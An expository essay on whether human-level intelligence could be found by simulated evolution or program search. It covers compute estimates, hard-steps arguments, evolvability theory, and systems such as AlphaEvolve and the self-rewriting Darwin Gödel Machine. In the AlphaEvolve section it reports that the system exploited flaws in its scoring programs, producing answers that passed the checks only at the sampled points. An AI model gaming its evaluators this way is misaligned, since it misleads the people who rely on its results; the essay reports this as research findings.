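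Many useful changes are also difficult to prove useful. Engineers usually find out whether a change improves a neural network by trying it, and it is hard to see what axioms about the world would let them prove it beforehand. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a much later system, uses tests instead of proofs.

So a universal procedure exists in the sense that it will eventually solve every problem that some program can solve and a computer can check, taking at most a constant factor longer than the fastest program. No procedure is fast on every problem. A procedure could still be fast on nearly all the problems people care about, but it would have to start with good guesses about those problems or learn to make such guesses.

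### How would the search recognise intelligence?

To find an intelligent program, Levin's search would need a quick test that intelligent programs pass and others fail. The test would have to be hard to pass by luck. A program that answers at random has one chance in 1,024 of getting ten yes/no questions right, so a search through a million such programs would turn up about a thousand false successes. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015), which is about measuring ability in any kind of agent, adapts Levin's search to tasks that involve chance. One success is not enough on these tasks, so the search has to repeat each test a varying number of times.

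Luck is fairly easy to deal with, because each extra yes/no question halves the number of lucky programs. Goldblum and colleagues make a similar calculation for choosing the best of 100 million models by testing them on 20,000 examples. With over 99% probability, the chosen model's error rate on new examples from the same source will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on the test.

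Cheating is harder to prevent. Suppose the shortest intelligent program has 10,000 bits and the test has 1,000 fixed yes/no questions. A program that stores the answers needs little more than 1,000 bits, so universal search would find it long before the intelligent one. The test therefore needs far more questions, or new ones for each candidate program. A computer can easily produce new arithmetic questions and check the answers. This is much harder for tasks like holding a conversation or planning a journey, which often have no agreed correct answer.

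The search multiplies the time taken by the test by 2^l, along with the running time. If a person had to talk to each program for five minutes, as in Turing's typed conversations, finding even a 20-bit program could take ten years.

Programs that learn are also harder to test. Turing's child program would know almost nothing at first, so it would fail a test on its first day. The search would have to teach each candidate before testing it. Schmidhuber describes the extreme case, in which success means doing well over an entire lifetime. Testing one program would then leave no time to try another.

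## How much computation would it take to evolve intelligence?

Natural selection produced human intelligence without any test for it. Animals only had to survive and reproduce, and after several hundred million years some of their descendants could prove theorems. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, builds a short argument on this precedent:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
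2. If evolution produced it, people can produce it too, before long.

Chalmers concludes that there will be human-level artificial intelligence before long, by which he means within centuries, unless a disaster or a deliberate decision prevents it. He supports the second premise by pointing out that we have intelligence and foresight, which evolution lacked, so we should be able to go much faster.

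Chalmers lists several ways to resist the argument. Evolution may have had supernatural help, or it may have needed an enormous amount of luck or a history too complicated to repeat. He answers by changing "produced" to "produced mechanically and nonmiraculously" in both premises. This makes the second premise easier to defend, but the first premise now depends on the unsettled question of luck.

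In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two arguments from evolution. One is that blind evolution produced intelligence, so the problem can't be extremely hard, and engineers will probably solve it by some method. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. But aeroplanes don't flap their wings, and engineers can't learn from this kind of precedent which method to use. The argument also requires some optimism about engineers, which the history of life can't justify.

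The other argument is that engineers will soon be able to run evolution on a computer, with as much selection as our ancestors went through. This argument depends on how much computation that would take, which Shulman and Bostrom try to calculate. Showing that intelligence could evolve on a computer is not enough. Levin's universal search would also find an intelligent program eventually, given a good enough test, but it would need more computation than anyone could supply.

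### Ten trillion trillion neurons

Computer scientists measure computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and computing speed in FLOPS, the number of operations per second.

Shulman and Bostrom leave most of the history of life out of their estimate. Computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to evolve the chemistry that powers a cell. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, and most of the computation needed to evolve them on a computer would go into testing each new variant by running its brain. The estimate therefore depends on how many neurons have been active in that time.

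Insects have most of the world's neurons. There are about 10^19 insects, and if each has 10^5 neurons, like a fruit fly, that makes 10^24. This estimate is high, because most small insects have only a few thousand neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiply it by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10^25. Humans add very little to the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10^7 people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

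To get through a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to run all these neurons a billion times faster than life. The speed it needs is therefore

10^25 neurons × 10^9 × (FLOPS per neuron)

The last factor depends on how much detail the simulation includes. The table gives the result for each kind of model that Shulman and Bostrom mention. The last column is the speed multiplied by the 3.2 × 10^7 seconds in a year.

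| Model of a neuron | FLOPS per neuron | Speed needed (FLOPS) | Total for the run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Realistic electrical model | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Detailed model with many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

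Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one should be 10^34. For 10^31 to be right, simulating a neuron would have to take only one operation every 17 minutes. They may have subtracted the same three factors of ten twice. The error doesn't affect their conclusion that the task was far out of reach. They compared the range with the K computer, then the fastest in the world, which ran at 10^16 FLOPS.

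### Worms instead of insects

Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the same quantity as part of a long report on when someone might be able to afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She took the average ancestor to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm. With about 10^21 animals alive at a time, each doing 10^4 FLOPS, their nervous systems would together do 10^25 operations per second. She put the first neurons about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds, so the total is

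10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOPS = 10^41 FLOP

This estimate is close to the corrected bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's range, but partly by luck, because two differences roughly cancel. A typical laboratory nematode has about 300 neurons, so Cotra's worms have about thirty times fewer neurons in total than Shulman and Bostrom's animals, but each neuron does about thirty times as much computation as in their most abstract model. Both estimates are rough and they use different animals, so their agreement adds only a little support.

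A count that includes all of life comes out much higher. In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, Yampolskiy (2018) attributes the failure to evolve useful programs to a lack of computation, and quotes an estimate by Mahoney. Mahoney assumes 10^31 cells, each copying a million letters of DNA about every 10^6 seconds, which adds up to 10^48 copying operations over three billion years. Including the other work that cells do with their genes brings the total closer to 10^50. Copying a letter is not the same as a FLOP, but the billionfold gap between this count and the one for neurons gives some idea of how much computation an engineer avoids by starting with neurons.

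The research institute Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though newer models may have used more. Training Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much computation as the K computer could have done in a year. Cotra's estimate is 200 trillion times larger than the Grok 4 figure.

Epoch AI also reports that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a training run would reach 10^41 FLOP about twenty years after Grok 4. The growth can't last that long, because much of it comes from buying more chips and running them for longer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that ordinary computers became ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that pace, better hardware would supply only three of the 14 factors of ten needed in those twenty years, and more spending would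 have to supply the other 11. If a run costs $100 million today, one that used 10^41 FLOP would then cost about $10^19, roughly 100,000 times what the world economy produces in a year. With hardware improvements alone, reaching 10^41 FLOP would take about 96 years, and reaching the top of the table would take 167.

### What could make it cheaper?

A computer search for intelligence could avoid some of the inefficiencies of natural selection. Natural selection keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and much of it consists of immune systems and parasites adapting to each other. It also favors intelligence only when intelligence improves reproductive success overall. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that an engineer could select for intelligence directly, using a series of gradually harder tests. They think avoiding such inefficiencies might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10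 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that nobody has a good basis for choosing between these numbers.

Savings in that range could leave the computation anywhere from hopeless to easy. Saving five factors of ten reduces 10^41 FLOP to 10^36, which is still far out of reach. Saving ten leaves 10^31, or about 20,000 times the computation used to train Grok 4. Saving 25 leaves 10^16, which a computer doing a trillion operations per second would finish in under three hours. People have already used far more computation than that on evolutionary algorithms without getting a human-level intelligence, so savings this large would have to come from a trick that nobody has found yet.

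A nematode lives for about two weeks, so testing each simulated worm for one hour instead of a full lifetime would cut the computation by a factor of about 300. Cotra mentions that smaller populations might also reduce it. A population of a billion instead of 10^21 would need a trillion times less computation if evolution took the same number of generations. But it would also produce a trillion times fewer mutations per generation, so evolution would probably take more generations. Judging by Avida, the graded tests are the most promising idea, but they are also the hardest to supply for general intelligence.

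Another way to reduce the computation is to stop imitating evolution. Cotra estimates that a human brain does about 10^24 FLOP between birth and the age of 32, which is less than the training run for Grok 4. Nearly all of evolution's estimated 10^41 FLOP therefore went into finding a brain that could learn so well. If engineers can design a good learner themselves, or train one by gradient descent, they don't need to repeat that search. Cotra's middle estimates for training a large neural network to a transformative level, using the methods of 2020, run from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. The figure depends mainly on how long the network has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did.

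Cotra therefore treats her evolution estimate more as an upper bound than as a forecast. She thinks people could improve on evolution fairly easily, but she leaves the estimate centred on 10^41 because she may have left out some computation, such as simulating the DNA of very simple ancestors. She sees about a 10% chance that training would take more computation than the estimate allows.

### What could make it more expensive?

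These figures cover only brains, but a simulation would also have to compute bodies and an environment. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects other people's estimates of this extra computation. Nuño Sempere's estimates for the environment range from 5 × 10^27 FLOP to at least 4 × 10^29, which is negligible compared with 10^41. At the other extreme, a blogger estimated that simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take 10^60. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about twenty hours trying to produce a better estimate and gave up, partly because they couldn't tell how simple a world could be and still produce intelligent life.

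Simulating the environment adds proportionally more computation when the brains are small. If a simulated world needs a billion operations per second for each animal in it, that is little compared with the 10^15 FLOPS Cotra estimates for a human brain. But it is 100,000 times the 10^4 FLOPS a worm's brain uses, and it would raise her total from 10^41 to 10^46.

Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best world for evolving intelligence would look much like nature. Programs that prove theorems or play games already work in very abstract surroundings, and an artificial environment could reward reasoning instead of fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. This seems right, but the artificial worlds researchers have built so far have usually stopped producing anything new. Using robots in the real world would avoid the computation needed for simulation, but robots can't live a billion times faster than animals,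 so Shulman and Bostrom think important stages of evolution could take millions of years.

Ahuja and Schmidt also tried to estimate an upper limit from energy use. They start with the energy Earth has received from the Sun and convert it into computation, which gives 6 × 10^40 FLOP at the efficiency of a human brain and 2 × 10^40 FLOP at that of a whole human body. They argue that the true figure should be lower because most organisms process information less efficiently than we do. Ege Erdil had earlier calculated 10^45 FLOP using the theoretical minimum energy for a computation. The results depend heavily on how much of the sunlight is counted, since almost none of it passes through an animal. They also cover only the computation evolution used, and an engineer could need more to repeat the result, for example if most attempts fail.

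### Survivors of the lottery

Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, a smooth path leads from the simplest nervous systems to human intelligence, and most planets with life eventually produce somebody like us. In the other, the path is so broken that only one planet in 10^1000 does. In both cases, every thinking species will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, because otherwise it wouldn't be there to ask. This is an *observation selection effect*, which means that the evidence we can collect depends on our being there to collect it.

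The effect matters because 10^41 FLOP is the computation needed for only one attempt. If intelligence evolves on one planet in a million, an engineer should expect to need about a million attempts, or 10^47 FLOP. If it evolves on one in 10^1000, the expected total is about 10^1041 FLOP, which is out of reach on any budget.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Suppose ten people are created if a fair coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each alone in a numbered room. You wake up in room 7. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

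According to the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were a random member of the people who exist. If the coin came up heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms, but if it came up tails, the chance was one in a hundred. So the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of heads.

The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence is evidence that many people exist. Before you look at the number on the door, tails is 100 times as likely as heads because it creates 100 times as many people. Seeing a low number then cancels this exactly, so the chance of heads is 1/2.

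Applied to evolution, self-indication makes the argument from precedent look very strong. If intelligence evolves easily, there are vastly more observers like us, so we should multiply the odds in favour of easy evolution by 10^1000. Our late arrival on Earth and the lack of any sign of aliens may suggest that intelligence is a little harder to evolve, but they don't make extreme difficulty plausible again. But hardly any evidence could outweigh a factor that large. Shulman and Bostrom note that the same principle would make us certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, as long as we thought it possible at all. It therefore seems unwise to rely on self-indication when planning a computing budget.

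Under the self-sampling assumption alone, we can't use the fact that we evolved to infer how hard it was. We have to look for evidence that we weren't bound to see.

It is probably not very hard for evolution to get from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved large brains, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also became clever after their ancestors separated from ours, about 300 million and 100 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. These animals are better evidence than we are, because our own ancestors had to evolve intelligence for us to be here asking the question, and theirs did not.

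The evidence is weaker than it looks in two ways. First, all these animals inherited neurons, which evolved only once according to Shulman and Bostrom, and they may have inherited some other lucky feature that nobody has noticed. Similarly, eyes evolved in many separate lineages, but all rely on some of the same inherited proteins and genes. Second, an octopus brain may work in a way that can't be extended to anything like ours, just as a chess program can't be extended to hold a conversation. No other living animal has reached the human level, although this may be because we got there first and took over.

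### Hard steps

The timing of our arrival is another clue. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligence took about as long to evolve as the Earth will remain habitable in total, and that this is an odd coincidence. The two have no obvious connection, since one depends on biology and the other on the Sun. If intelligence usually took much less time, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, the few species that evolve it will tend to do so late, as we did. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer, and that species like us are very rare.

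His explanation was that evolution had to get through a few *hard steps*, each of which would take longer, on average, than the time available on Earth. The economist Robin Hanson compared this to picking locks. Suppose people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Almost everyone fails. Among those who succeed, the three hardest locks take about the same time, a fraction of an hour each, because anyone who needed much longer ran out of time. We therefore can't tell from the successful attempts how hard each of those three locks was.

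The timing of our appearance gives some information about how many hard steps there were. The chance of completing n hard steps by time t is roughly proportional to t^n. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for 5.5 billion years and we appeared after 4.4 billion, or 80% of that time. Then, among similar planets where intelligence evolves before habitability ends, a fraction 0.8^n will have it as early as we did.

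| Hard steps | Successful planets at least as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 1 in 5 billion |

A handful of hard steps fits our history well, but if there had been a hundred, it would be extremely unlikely that we still had a billion years left. Shulman and Bostrom use this to reject the idea that luck helped our ancestors at every stage. They add that probably at most one hard step happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

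The table limits how many steps there were, but not how unlikely each one was. Suppose there were only two, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening during the Earth's habitable time. The chance that both happen in the right order is about one in two million. If an engineer had to repeat both steps, Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP would rise to about 2 × 10^47.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any hard steps. They start with the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals, and our species. Each seems to have happened only once, and they are spaced fairly evenly, about 0.84 billion years apart on average. This is what we would expect from Carter's model.

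Mills and colleagues think the environment may explain the timing equally well. Much of Earth's early history was unsuitable for complex cells and animals, let alone people. If each step became likely soon after conditions allowed it, we arrived late because the planet took billions of years to become habitable for creatures like us. Carter had assumed that the environment did not delay evolution in this way. Steps that seem to have happened only once need not have been improbable, since other lineages may have taken them and died out.

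Mills and colleagues do not claim to have falsified the hard-steps model, and five events on one planet are too few to decide between that model and their own. But if they are right, evolving intelligence may take less computation than its history on Earth suggests, because a programmer doesn't have to wait for an atmosphere to fill with oxygen.

Starting with simulated neurons would also avoid many of the hard steps, if there were any, because four of the five candidates happened before there were nervous systems. The fifth, the origin of our own species, is what the programmer wants to reproduce. Neurons may have been a hard step too, and a programmer who copies them imperfectly could lose something important without knowing it.

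### What can selection find in reasonable time?

Evolution must have found brains by following a path of useful changes, because it could not have tried every possible DNA sequence. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. There are about 10^40 possible sequences of DNA only 66 letters long, and a single gene often has more than a thousand letters. The computation needed to evolve something therefore depends on whether such a path to it exists.

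The computer scientist Leslie Valiant turned this into a mathematical question in *Evolvability* (2009). He treats an organism as a function that turns circumstances into actions. In each set of circumstances one action is best, and the organism's performance is its average success over all the circumstances it meets. In every generation, the current organism has a limited number of mutant offspring, each with a limited number of experiences. If any mutants perform noticeably better than the current organism, one of them replaces it; otherwise, one that performs about equally well does.

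Valiant calls a class of functions *evolvable* if some scheme of mutation can get close to any function in the class, from any starting point, within polynomial limits. The numbers of generations, offspring and experiences may grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs, n, such as n³. Exponential growth, such as 2^n, is too fast. For 100 inputs, n³ is a million and 2^n is about 10^30.

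Two kinds of rule show the difference. Suppose each input is on half the time, independently of the others, and only inputs 1, 2 and 3 matter. With an "all" rule, the organism should act only if all three are on. With a "parity" rule, it should act if an odd number of them are on. The table shows how often an organism chooses correctly if it uses the right kind of rule but watches only some of the inputs.

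| Inputs the organism watches | "All" rule | Parity rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 1 and 2 | 87.5% | 50% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 100% | 100% |

Each step toward an "all" rule raises the score, so selection can find the rule piece by piece. Watching an irrelevant input can also raise the score a little, but later mutations can replace that input with a useful one. Valiant proved that "all" rules are evolvable under these conditions.

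With a parity rule, an organism does no better than guessing until it uses exactly the right inputs. Suppose the correct answer depends on whether an odd number of inputs 1, 2 and 3 are on. An organism that uses only inputs 1 and 2 is right whenever input 3 is off and wrong whenever it is on, so it is right in half of all possible cases. The XOR function in the Avida experiments is a parity rule with two inputs, which is small enough to find by chance, but with 100 inputs there are about 10^30 possible parity rules.

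Using some other kind of rule along the way doesn't help either. We can measure how closely two rules agree by subtracting the share of cases where they disagree from the share where they agree. For any rule, the squares of its agreement with every possible parity rule add up to one, so it can have an agreement of 0.01 or more, in either direction, with at most 10,000 parity rules. It will match each of the other parity rules between 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, which an organism with limited experience can hardly tell from chance. Testing a trillion organisms would therefore rule out at most 10^16 of the 10^30 possible parity rules.

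Yet parity is easy to learn from individual examples. Each example gives an equation about which inputs matter, and a little over 100 random examples are usually enough to identify those inputs. Selection can't do this because it responds to an organism's overall success rather than to each choice.

A learner that makes *statistical queries* can ask for averages over many examples but never sees an individual example. Valiant showed that anything evolvable can be learned this way. Vitaly Feldman proved in *Evolvability from Learning Algorithms* (2008) that evolution is equivalent to a restricted version of this learning, in which the learner can ask only how well a guess agrees with the right answer. As long as the mix of circumstances is fixed, everything learnable from statistical queries is still evolvable. If a single scheme of mutation has to work for every possible mix, evolution becomes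 weaker, and even "all" rules are no longer evolvable.

When gradient descent averages each slope over many examples and calculates it with limited precision, it is close to this kind of learner and also has trouble with large parity rules. So evolution's failure with parity is no reason to expect it to fail where gradient descent succeeds. But Feldman's proof uses mutations designed to carry out the steps of a learning algorithm. It shows that a suitable scheme of mutation exists, but does not show whether random changes to DNA or to a computer program would do as well.

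In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), Krishnendu Chatterjee, Andreas Pavlogiannis and colleagues studied how the time evolution takes to find a useful genetic sequence grows with the sequence's length. On many fitness landscapes this time grows exponentially, even if there are many useful sequences and each has a broad slope around it that selection can climb.

A fitness slope doesn't help much if the population never reaches the bottom of it. Suppose the target is a DNA sequence of 1,000 letters, and selection can guide the search once half of them are right. DNA has four letters, so a random sequence gets about a quarter right, and only about one in 10^64 gets at least half right. For a target twice as long, only about one in 10^127 does.

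Chatterjee and colleagues also found a way for evolution to avoid this wait. Cells sometimes duplicate a gene by accident, which leaves a spare copy free to change while the original keeps working. If this happens repeatedly, evolution keeps getting new copies that start from the same sequence. If that sequence is k changes away from a useful one, most copies mutate in the wrong direction, but the expected time to success grows only like L^(k + 1), which is polynomial. With 1,000 letters and two changes to make, about one copy in 4.5 million gets both right with its first two mutations, and 4.5 million is a small number for a population of bacteria.

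Evolution can produce complex features, as it did in Avida, if each new one is only a few changes from something that already exists. The proof assumes such a starting point but doesn't show that one exists for any particular organ.

We can't tell from these theorems whether intelligence is more like an "all" rule or more like parity, because nobody has a precise description of the function that a human brain computes. Exponential growth may not matter if the difficult part is small, and a polynomial number of generations can still be too many. Yampolskiy quotes an estimate that there have been about a trillion generations since life began. If a brain with n relevant inputs took n^10 generations to evolve, one with 100 inputs would take 10^20, which is a hundred million times more than that estimate.

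Evolution may also have had an easier target than these theorems suggest. It only had to produce a brain that could learn things like reading and algebra from individual experiences, not one that already knew them. A creature with such a brain can work out a parity rule during its lifetime, even though selection could never have built the rule into it. Nobody yet knows how many useful steps lead from a worm's nervous system to a brain that can learn this way, or how far apart those steps are.

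## What have evolutionary methods produced in AI so far?

People have been trying to get machines to find programs by trial and reward since Friedberg's experiments in 1958. Yampolskiy reviewed the results in 2018 and concluded that nobody had evolved a non-trivial program from scratch without human help. He called a program non-trivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. "From scratch" meant that the search could use existing software libraries but didn't start with an existing version of the program.

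Yampolskiy's most extreme example is AI Programmer, a system by Becker and Gottschlich that needed 5,700 generations to evolve a program that prints "hi". Even then, random characters, including unmatched brackets, followed the working part of the program. A program that prints "I love all humans" took about six million generations. Yampolskiy wondered whether it was unfair to single out one unreviewed paper, but he also quoted a review by Woodward and Bai, who found that evolved programs had never contained more than two nested loops. He thought the field's better results, such as two patentable inventions from a 28.8-day run on Koza's 1,000-node computer, were optimisation rather than programming.

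Yampolskiy considered several explanations. Thousands of researchers might all have made mistakes, or their algorithms might not represent evolution properly. The simulated environments might be too simple, the computers too slow, or software unsuited to evolution. Darwin's theory might also be incomplete, though he would accept that only after ruling out everything else. He thought a lack of computing power was the most likely problem, and pointed out that neural networks had also disappointed for decades before they had enough data and computation. In his conclusion he added that working programs are scattered through a huge space, with no gradual path from one to the next.

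He was reluctant to say that software can't evolve, because he thought this would also count against the standard explanation of how species arose. That doesn't follow, because small changes are far more likely to break a program than a genome.

Yampolskiy ended with a challenge to produce an experiment that "evolves non-trivial software from scratch and without human help". He also guessed that artificial general intelligence, once it existed, could supply a fitness function clever enough for programs to evolve, so that evolved programs would be a product of AI rather than its cause.

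### Better mutations

The largest change since 2018 has been in how programs are mutated. Researchers now ask a language model to suggest a change to a program, rather than altering it at random, and then run the new program and score it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces this idea to a system called Evolution through Large Models, which used language models trained on code as "intelligent mutation operators".

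One of the edits in an experiment described below added a setting called "weight_decay", which discourages a program's numbers from growing too large. An ordinary keyboard has 95 characters, so random typing would produce those 12 characters about once in 5 × 10^23 attempts, and they would also have to land in the right place. A language model can suggest the edit within a few attempts because it has learned from a lot of code in which programmers made the same choice. In the terms used for Levin's search, the model gives useful programs a much higher starting probability.

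This helps with the problem that defeated Friedberg. A language model can change several lines together so that they still work with each other, and most of its edits produce a program that runs. It can also read the earlier programs and their scores, whereas random mutations don't depend on what has already failed.

### AlphaEvolve

The best-known system of this kind comes from Google DeepMind. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain, the user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

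1. It takes a parent program from a database, along with some other programs for inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores, and instructions. The user can add equations, advice or research papers.
3. A language model proposes an edit, usually as a passage to find and a passage to put in its place.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edit, runs the new program and scores it. Easy tests come first, so weak programs don't use up time on the expensive ones.
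5. The new program and its scores go into the database.

The database has to keep a variety of programs as well as the best ones, since a mediocre program may contain an idea that proves useful later. Novikov and colleagues used two language models, a fast one that produced many suggestions and a stronger one that produced fewer but better ones. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines of code and needs only thousands of suggestions, whereas FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, could evolve only 10 to 20 lines and needed millions.

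AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The ordinary way takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve's method also works for complex numbers. It uses only 2% fewer multiplications than Strassen's, but the saving grows when a large matrix is divided into blocks and the method is applied again at each level. For matrices with 4,096 rows, which need six levels, the saving is about 12%. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known methods for 14 matrix sizes in total.

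AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method by evolving a program that uses gradient descent to search for such methods. The starting program already used gradient descent. Across 15 mutations, the language models changed how the search began, how it measured error and how much randomness it used.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Some improvements were tiny. The best known bound on a problem set by Paul Erdős, for example, fell from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Google has used AlphaEvolve on its own systems too, where it found a better way to schedule work in data centres and sped up the training of the language model that AlphaEvolve relies on.

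Other groups have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, so the method doesn't seem to depend on anything only Google has.

### Sixty-seven problems

Four researchers, including the leading mathematician Terence Tao, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in a larger study, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025). AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several, but it also failed on many.

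They usually asked it to evolve search programs, as in the matrix work. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best answer found so far. Running the language model takes a lot of computation, but a single program it suggests can search through millions of candidates with little. Programs that made large, rough improvements tended to do well early in a run, while those that made fine adjustments did well later.

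In a harder version of the task, AlphaEvolve had to write a program that would solve a problem at every size, and each program was scored on many sizes. In one case AlphaEvolve found a general construction, a second AI system proved that it worked, and a third turned the proof into a form that a computer could check. This was possible only because the proof was fairly simple.

Georgiev and colleagues spent a few dollars to beat the published record on one problem, using a small language model across many runs. The small model needed about twice as many calls as a stronger one, but cost between a fifteenth and a thirtieth as much for the same amount of text. On a harder problem, the small model never found the most elaborate answers. Mixing the two models sometimes worked better than using only the strong one, perhaps because the weaker model's odd suggestions added variety.

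Scoring rules mattered as much in AlphaEvolve as they did in Avida. One problem is to find how many cylinders can all touch each other. Counting the cylinders that touch gives no credit for a near miss, so the researchers scored the distances between them instead, which made the search faster and more successful. AlphaEvolve also exploited flaws in the scoring programs. For example, when a program checked a condition only at certain points, AlphaEvolve could find answers that satisfied the condition at those points but broke it in between.

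Advice from people made a large difference too. One task was to find the smallest set of points in a q × q grid with a certain geometric property. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out roughly q log q points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, but not how, and it eventually did so. For a grid with q = 10,201, that raises the number of points left out from roughly a hundred thousand to about a million.

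Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve is good at finding answers that people could have found with existing mathematics but hadn't taken the time to look for. They don't recommend it for problems that need a deep new idea.

### An agent that rewrites itself

AlphaEvolve improves programs that people give it, but it doesn't change its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is an agent that rewrites its own code. It tests whether a change helps, whereas Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine had to prove that a change would help before making it.

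Each agent consists of a language model and the code around it, which contains its instructions, tools and workflow. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent analyses records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The copy then attempts a set of tasks, and the system adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

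After 80 rounds, the best agent could view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole file. It could also make several attempts at a task and use a language model to choose the best result. The table compares this agent with the first one on two sets of programming tasks.

| Tasks | Language model | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
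| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The second and third rows use models that weren't used in that run, so the changes must be useful more generally. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as the agent that evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent transferred less well, scoring only 24.5% on SWE-bench.

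Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SWE-bench tasks had probably appeared in the models' training data. This could raise both agents' scores, but it doesn't easily explain why one scored so much higher than the other with the same model. Luck is a more serious problem, because picking the best of many agents favours those that were lucky. The winning agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search but 30.7% on the full set, and chance alone can easily move a score on 50 tasks by seven points.

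Zhang and colleagues also ran two restricted versions. In one, the first agent wrote all the changes, so improvements to later agents didn't make them better at improving others, and progress soon slowed. The other kept no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so one bad change made later progress harder. In the full version, two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, much as harmful mutations came before EQU in some Avida populations.

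A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost a lot in language model fees. The resulting agent was comparable to the best human-designed open-source agent that SWE-bench's organisers had checked, but worse than the best commercial agents.

The agents write their own modified copies, so the system looks a little like what the self-copying reading of the claim describes. But a fixed program decides which agents reproduce, using a score that people chose, so this is still breeding. The agents couldn't change that program or the parameters of their language models. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes successors that can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides evolution with a measure based on the clade, meaning an agent together with its descendants.

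### Evolving parts of AI systems

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) takes on more computationally demanding problems, searching for better neural network designs, training data and training methods. It adds a library of human knowledge and an "analyzer" to a loop like AlphaEvolve's. The language model receives relevant entries from the library before each suggestion, and the analyzer reads the detailed results of each experiment and writes a short report for later rounds.

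To search for network designs, Xu and colleagues started with DeltaNet, which handles long texts with less computation than an ordinary transformer. They filled the library with about 150 entries from 100 research papers. In 1,773 rounds, the system produced 1,350 candidates. It tested them first at about 20 million parameters, then tested the promising ones at 340 million, where 105 beat DeltaNet. The researchers then trained five of these at 1.3 billion parameters.

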